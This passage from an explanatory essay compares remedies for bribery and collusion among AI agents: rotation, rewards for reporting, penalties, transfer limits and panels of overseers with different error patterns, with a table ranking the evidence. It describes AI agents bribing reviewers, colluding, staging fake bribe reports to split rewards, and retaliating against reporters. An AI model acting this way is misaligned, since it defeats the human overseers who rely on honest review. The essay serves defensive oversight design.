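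When pairs stayed fixed, players offered an average of 2.93 points per round, and recipients chose the harmful option 43.3% of the time. When Abbink changed the pairs at random after each round, the average offer fell to 1.65 points and the share of harmful choices to 14.3%. Recipients who accepted a bribe were also less likely to return the favour. The fixed pairs came from an earlier experiment with the same rules, so the comparison is slightly weaker than if participants had been randomly assigned to the two groups at the same time.

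In most later experiments, rotation reduced corrupt decisions, but the results differ on whether it discourages offers. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that rotation lowered the share of bribes that officials accepted but not the share of firms that offered them. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, bribed officials in both countries returned the favour less often to strangers, and German firms offered fewer and smaller bribes.

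Rotation can also come too late or cover too few people. In Murray's study, players kept choosing each other even when others were more productive. Rotation slowed the formation of new alliances but didn't break up existing ones. In *Improving Truthful Reporting of Polluting Firms by Rotating Inspectors*, Shen, Betz and colleagues (2020) used groups of three in which a firm reported its emissions, a verifier checked the report and an official could check both. Rotating everyone made firms and verifiers more honest, but partial rotation had no such effect. None of the arrangements significantly changed how the officials behaved. A company that rotates its AI reviewers but leaves the same agent in charge of combining their verdicts might therefore gain little.

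Abbink expected rotation to work partly because a briber can't predict how a stranger will respond. But if the overseers are copies of one AI model, an offer that worked on one will probably work on the next. The company should therefore rotate among different models and keep the dominant agent from passing on a record of earlier deals. The newcomer also needs a reason to stay honest. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid give the example of France, where three mobile operators had avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth entered the market in 2012 and forced them to compete (*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, 2026). The fourth operator profited from competing, whereas newcomers in Cahyono's experiments earned points for joining the collusion and often joined.

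Abbink didn't measure the drawbacks of rotation. Tirole noted that newcomers know less about the work, which is the main drawback for AI reviewers.

### Rewards for reporting

Competition authorities try to make members of a price-fixing cartel race one another to confess. The first company to report the cartel escapes the fine, and companies that confess later get smaller reductions. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion, while MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues describe this case and propose similar rewards for AI agents, but don't test them.

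Such cases prove that conspirators sometimes confess, but not that leniency prevents cartels. Authorities can count only the cartels they discover, so a rise in confessions could mean that the policy works or that there are more cartels. Leniency could even make a cartel more attractive, because a member knows it can get out without a fine.

Experimenters can also observe bribes that nobody reports. In *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026) studied 2,506 people in nine countries and found that bribery fell substantially when a monitor who could report it was present. Participants bribed less because they expected exposure. This supports adding a separate overseer that watches for bribes, but it doesn't show whether someone who has already joined a corrupt deal would report it. The best evidence from AI agents on that question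 is the simulation by Liu and colleagues, in which rewards for reporting made honesty deposits more effective.

Rewarding reports of bribery also gives agents a reason to stage bribes. Suppose the company gives a reviewer 60 units of computing time for a proven report and takes 40 from the briber. The coding agent and the reviewer can stage a bribe, have the reviewer report it, and split the net gain of 20 units. To prevent this, the company has to make the penalty larger than the reward or stop the reviewer from sharing the reward. Idowu and colleagues warn of a similar scheme in which agents take turns colluding and reporting.

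A reviewer might also report an innocent agent. The company can discourage this by charging *k* for a report that turns out to be false. If the reward is *w*, filing a report pays off when the reviewer's confidence that it is right exceeds

*k* / (*w* + *k*).

With a reward of 60 and a charge of 20, a reviewer gains on average by reporting whenever it is more than 25% confident. Raising the charge to 60 moves the threshold to 50%, which reduces false reports but also deters reviewers with reasonable suspicions. Either way, the company must be able to find out whether a report is true. A human whistleblower can hand over emails, while an AI agent may offer only its own summary of what happened. Complete logs of messages and transfers would make reports of bribery much easier to check.

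The coding agent might punish a reviewer for reporting by cutting off its computing time. Idowu and colleagues describe Banerjee's proposal for a similar problem in pricing software. The proposal guarantees the revenue of the first seller to abandon a high cartel price, but pays only if the other sellers retaliate. In theory, the guarantee breaks up the cartel without having to be paid. An AI company could similarly promise to replace any computing time that a reviewer loses by reporting.

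Even a generous reward does nothing if the overseer doesn't recognise that it has something to report. An overseer that has come to accept short summaries as enough evidence, as Cahyono's agents seem to have done, could let bad changes through for months without seeing any reason to report itself or its partner.

### Finding and punishing the briber

A fine deters a truck maker because the company has money and will still exist when the fine is due. An AI agent may own nothing, and it may stop running before anyone investigates.

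Idowu and colleagues suggest lowering a colluding agent's score, taking away some of its tools or communication channels, or excluding it from the system. They cite simulations by Chica and colleagues in which a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average almost eliminated collusion. But those agents were simple programs that learned directly from their payoffs. A language model that doesn't learn while it works will respond to a lower score only if it knows about the penalty and its training or instructions lead it to care. In Cahyono's experiments, a deduction worked much better on one model when a message explained what it was for. Taking away an agent's tools is more dependable because it limits what the agent can do next, even if it doesn't deter the agent.

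The company also has to decide whether to penalize one copy of a model or all of them. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change a sanctioned model by 1% and release it under a new name with a clean record. Similarly, if a company shuts down one corrupt copy and starts another with the same weights and instructions, the new copy will probably make the same offers. It would be safer to treat evidence against one copy as evidence against all of them.

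The guilty agent can be hard to find when several agents raise prices without discussing it. An explicit bribe should be easier to trace, because it involves an offer and usually a transfer. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident could post under one another's names, so the company has to verify identities itself.

Stable identities make punishment possible but also help corrupt partners find each other again. Idowu and colleagues suggest both tracking agents over time and changing their pseudonyms. A company can do both if it records each agent's permanent identity privately and shows the other agents only a temporary name. This fails if the dominant agent can recognise a reviewer by its writing style.

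### Limiting what agents can give each other

A company could also prevent the bribe itself. A coding agent rarely needs the power to set its reviewer's budget, grade the reviewer's work or keep the reviewer's processes running. If a scheduler that neither agent controls handles these things, the coding agent loses most of what it could offer the reviewer.

A limit on transfers between two agents has to cap the total that passes between them, not just each day's transfers. Suppose the coding agent can transfer at most 5 units of computing time a day to its reviewer, each worth 3 to the reviewer, and a report earns the reviewer 40. One day's transfers are worth at most 15, less than the 40 for reporting, but five days of transfers are worth up to 75.

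Information is harder to limit because a single leaked test answer could be worth more than days of computing time. Idowu and colleagues recommend restricting messages to what the task requires. For instance, a reviewer could receive only the code and its tests, and reply with a verdict, a line number and a failing test. The European Commission used a similar approach with container shipping companies, which were announcing future price rises that their competitors could follow. It made them stop publishing non-binding price intentions but didn't fine them.

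The human evidence for limiting transfers is mostly indirect. Central payment in Gujarat stopped factories from paying auditors openly, but factories could still have paid secretly, and the trial didn't test central payment alone. Strict limits also hinder honest teamwork, and agents may find other ways to signal, such as the order in which they act. A reviewer that can send only fixed messages also needs a separate channel for reporting a bribe to the company.

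### Why several overseers may count as fewer

Adding overseers protects a company only if they don't all fail together. Measuring this takes some care, because good models agree often simply by being right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, they have covered half the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

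(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to include each model's confidence. They compared 130 models and found that the mistakes of more capable models were more alike, even when different developers had built them.

AI judges also favoured models that resembled them. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). After Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy, all nine judges still gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. A likely reason is that judges miss errors they would have made themselves. A dominant agent that resembles its overseer could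 therefore get some bad work approved without a bribe.

The pattern has continued with newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By Kohli's panel formula, those three judges amount to 1.41 independent votes. Even when all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

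Using models from different companies doesn't solve this. The three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel all came from different developers. Hossain and colleagues got more independent votes by mixing leading models with smaller open ones, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. Six leading and five small models were equivalent to 3.83 independent votes, compared with 1.88 for the six alone. But the small models were right only 66% of the time. On one set of questions, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of the three leading judges. On another, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% to 68.0%.

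If overseers that make the same mistakes also accept the same bribes, the effect could be large. Suppose each of two overseers has a 30% chance of accepting an offer. The chance that both accept is

*q*² + *r* · *q* · (1 − *q*),

where *q* is 0.3 and *r* is the correlation between their decisions. That is 9% if they decide independently, 10.5% if *r* is 0.07, and about 21% if *r* is 0.56. In the earlier example of five overseers, a rule that lets any one of them stop a change would therefore protect the company much less than the bribe prices suggest.

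Hossain and colleagues found that watching for rising correlation among judges can fail to detect corruption. When errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as the majority became less reliable. A dominant agent that bribes three of ten reviewers could produce the same pattern. A company that already suspects a particular group can count how many reviewers outside the group support each decision, and look more closely at decisions with little outside support.

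### Ranking the remedies

The ranking below gives the most weight to randomised tests with real consequences. The evidence on shared errors comes from AI systems, but it concerns mistakes rather than bribes, so it ranks below the human experiments on corruption. The remedies needn't be adopted in this order. For example, little direct evidence supports removing the reviewer's budget from the coding agent's control, but doing so is so easy that a company has little reason to wait.

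| Remedy | Strength of evidence | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent assignment and pay, with rechecks | Strong for human auditors, from one large field trial of the whole package | Careful rechecks and fully funded reviews |
| Rotation | Fairly strong for people in laboratory games, but weaker when rotation is partial or starts late | Less knowledge of the project |
| Rewards for reporting | Moderate, from wide use against cartels, a human experiment with monitors and a simulation with AI agents | Payments, investigations and false reports |
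| Overseers with different weaknesses | Good for reducing shared errors, untested against bribes | Less accurate reviewers and more false alarms |
| Penalties for the briber | Limited, mainly from simulations of pricing software | Investigations, and less useful cooperation if agents become too cautious |
| Limits on transfers | Weak, mostly reasoning and indirect human evidence | Slower teamwork and a separate channel for reports |
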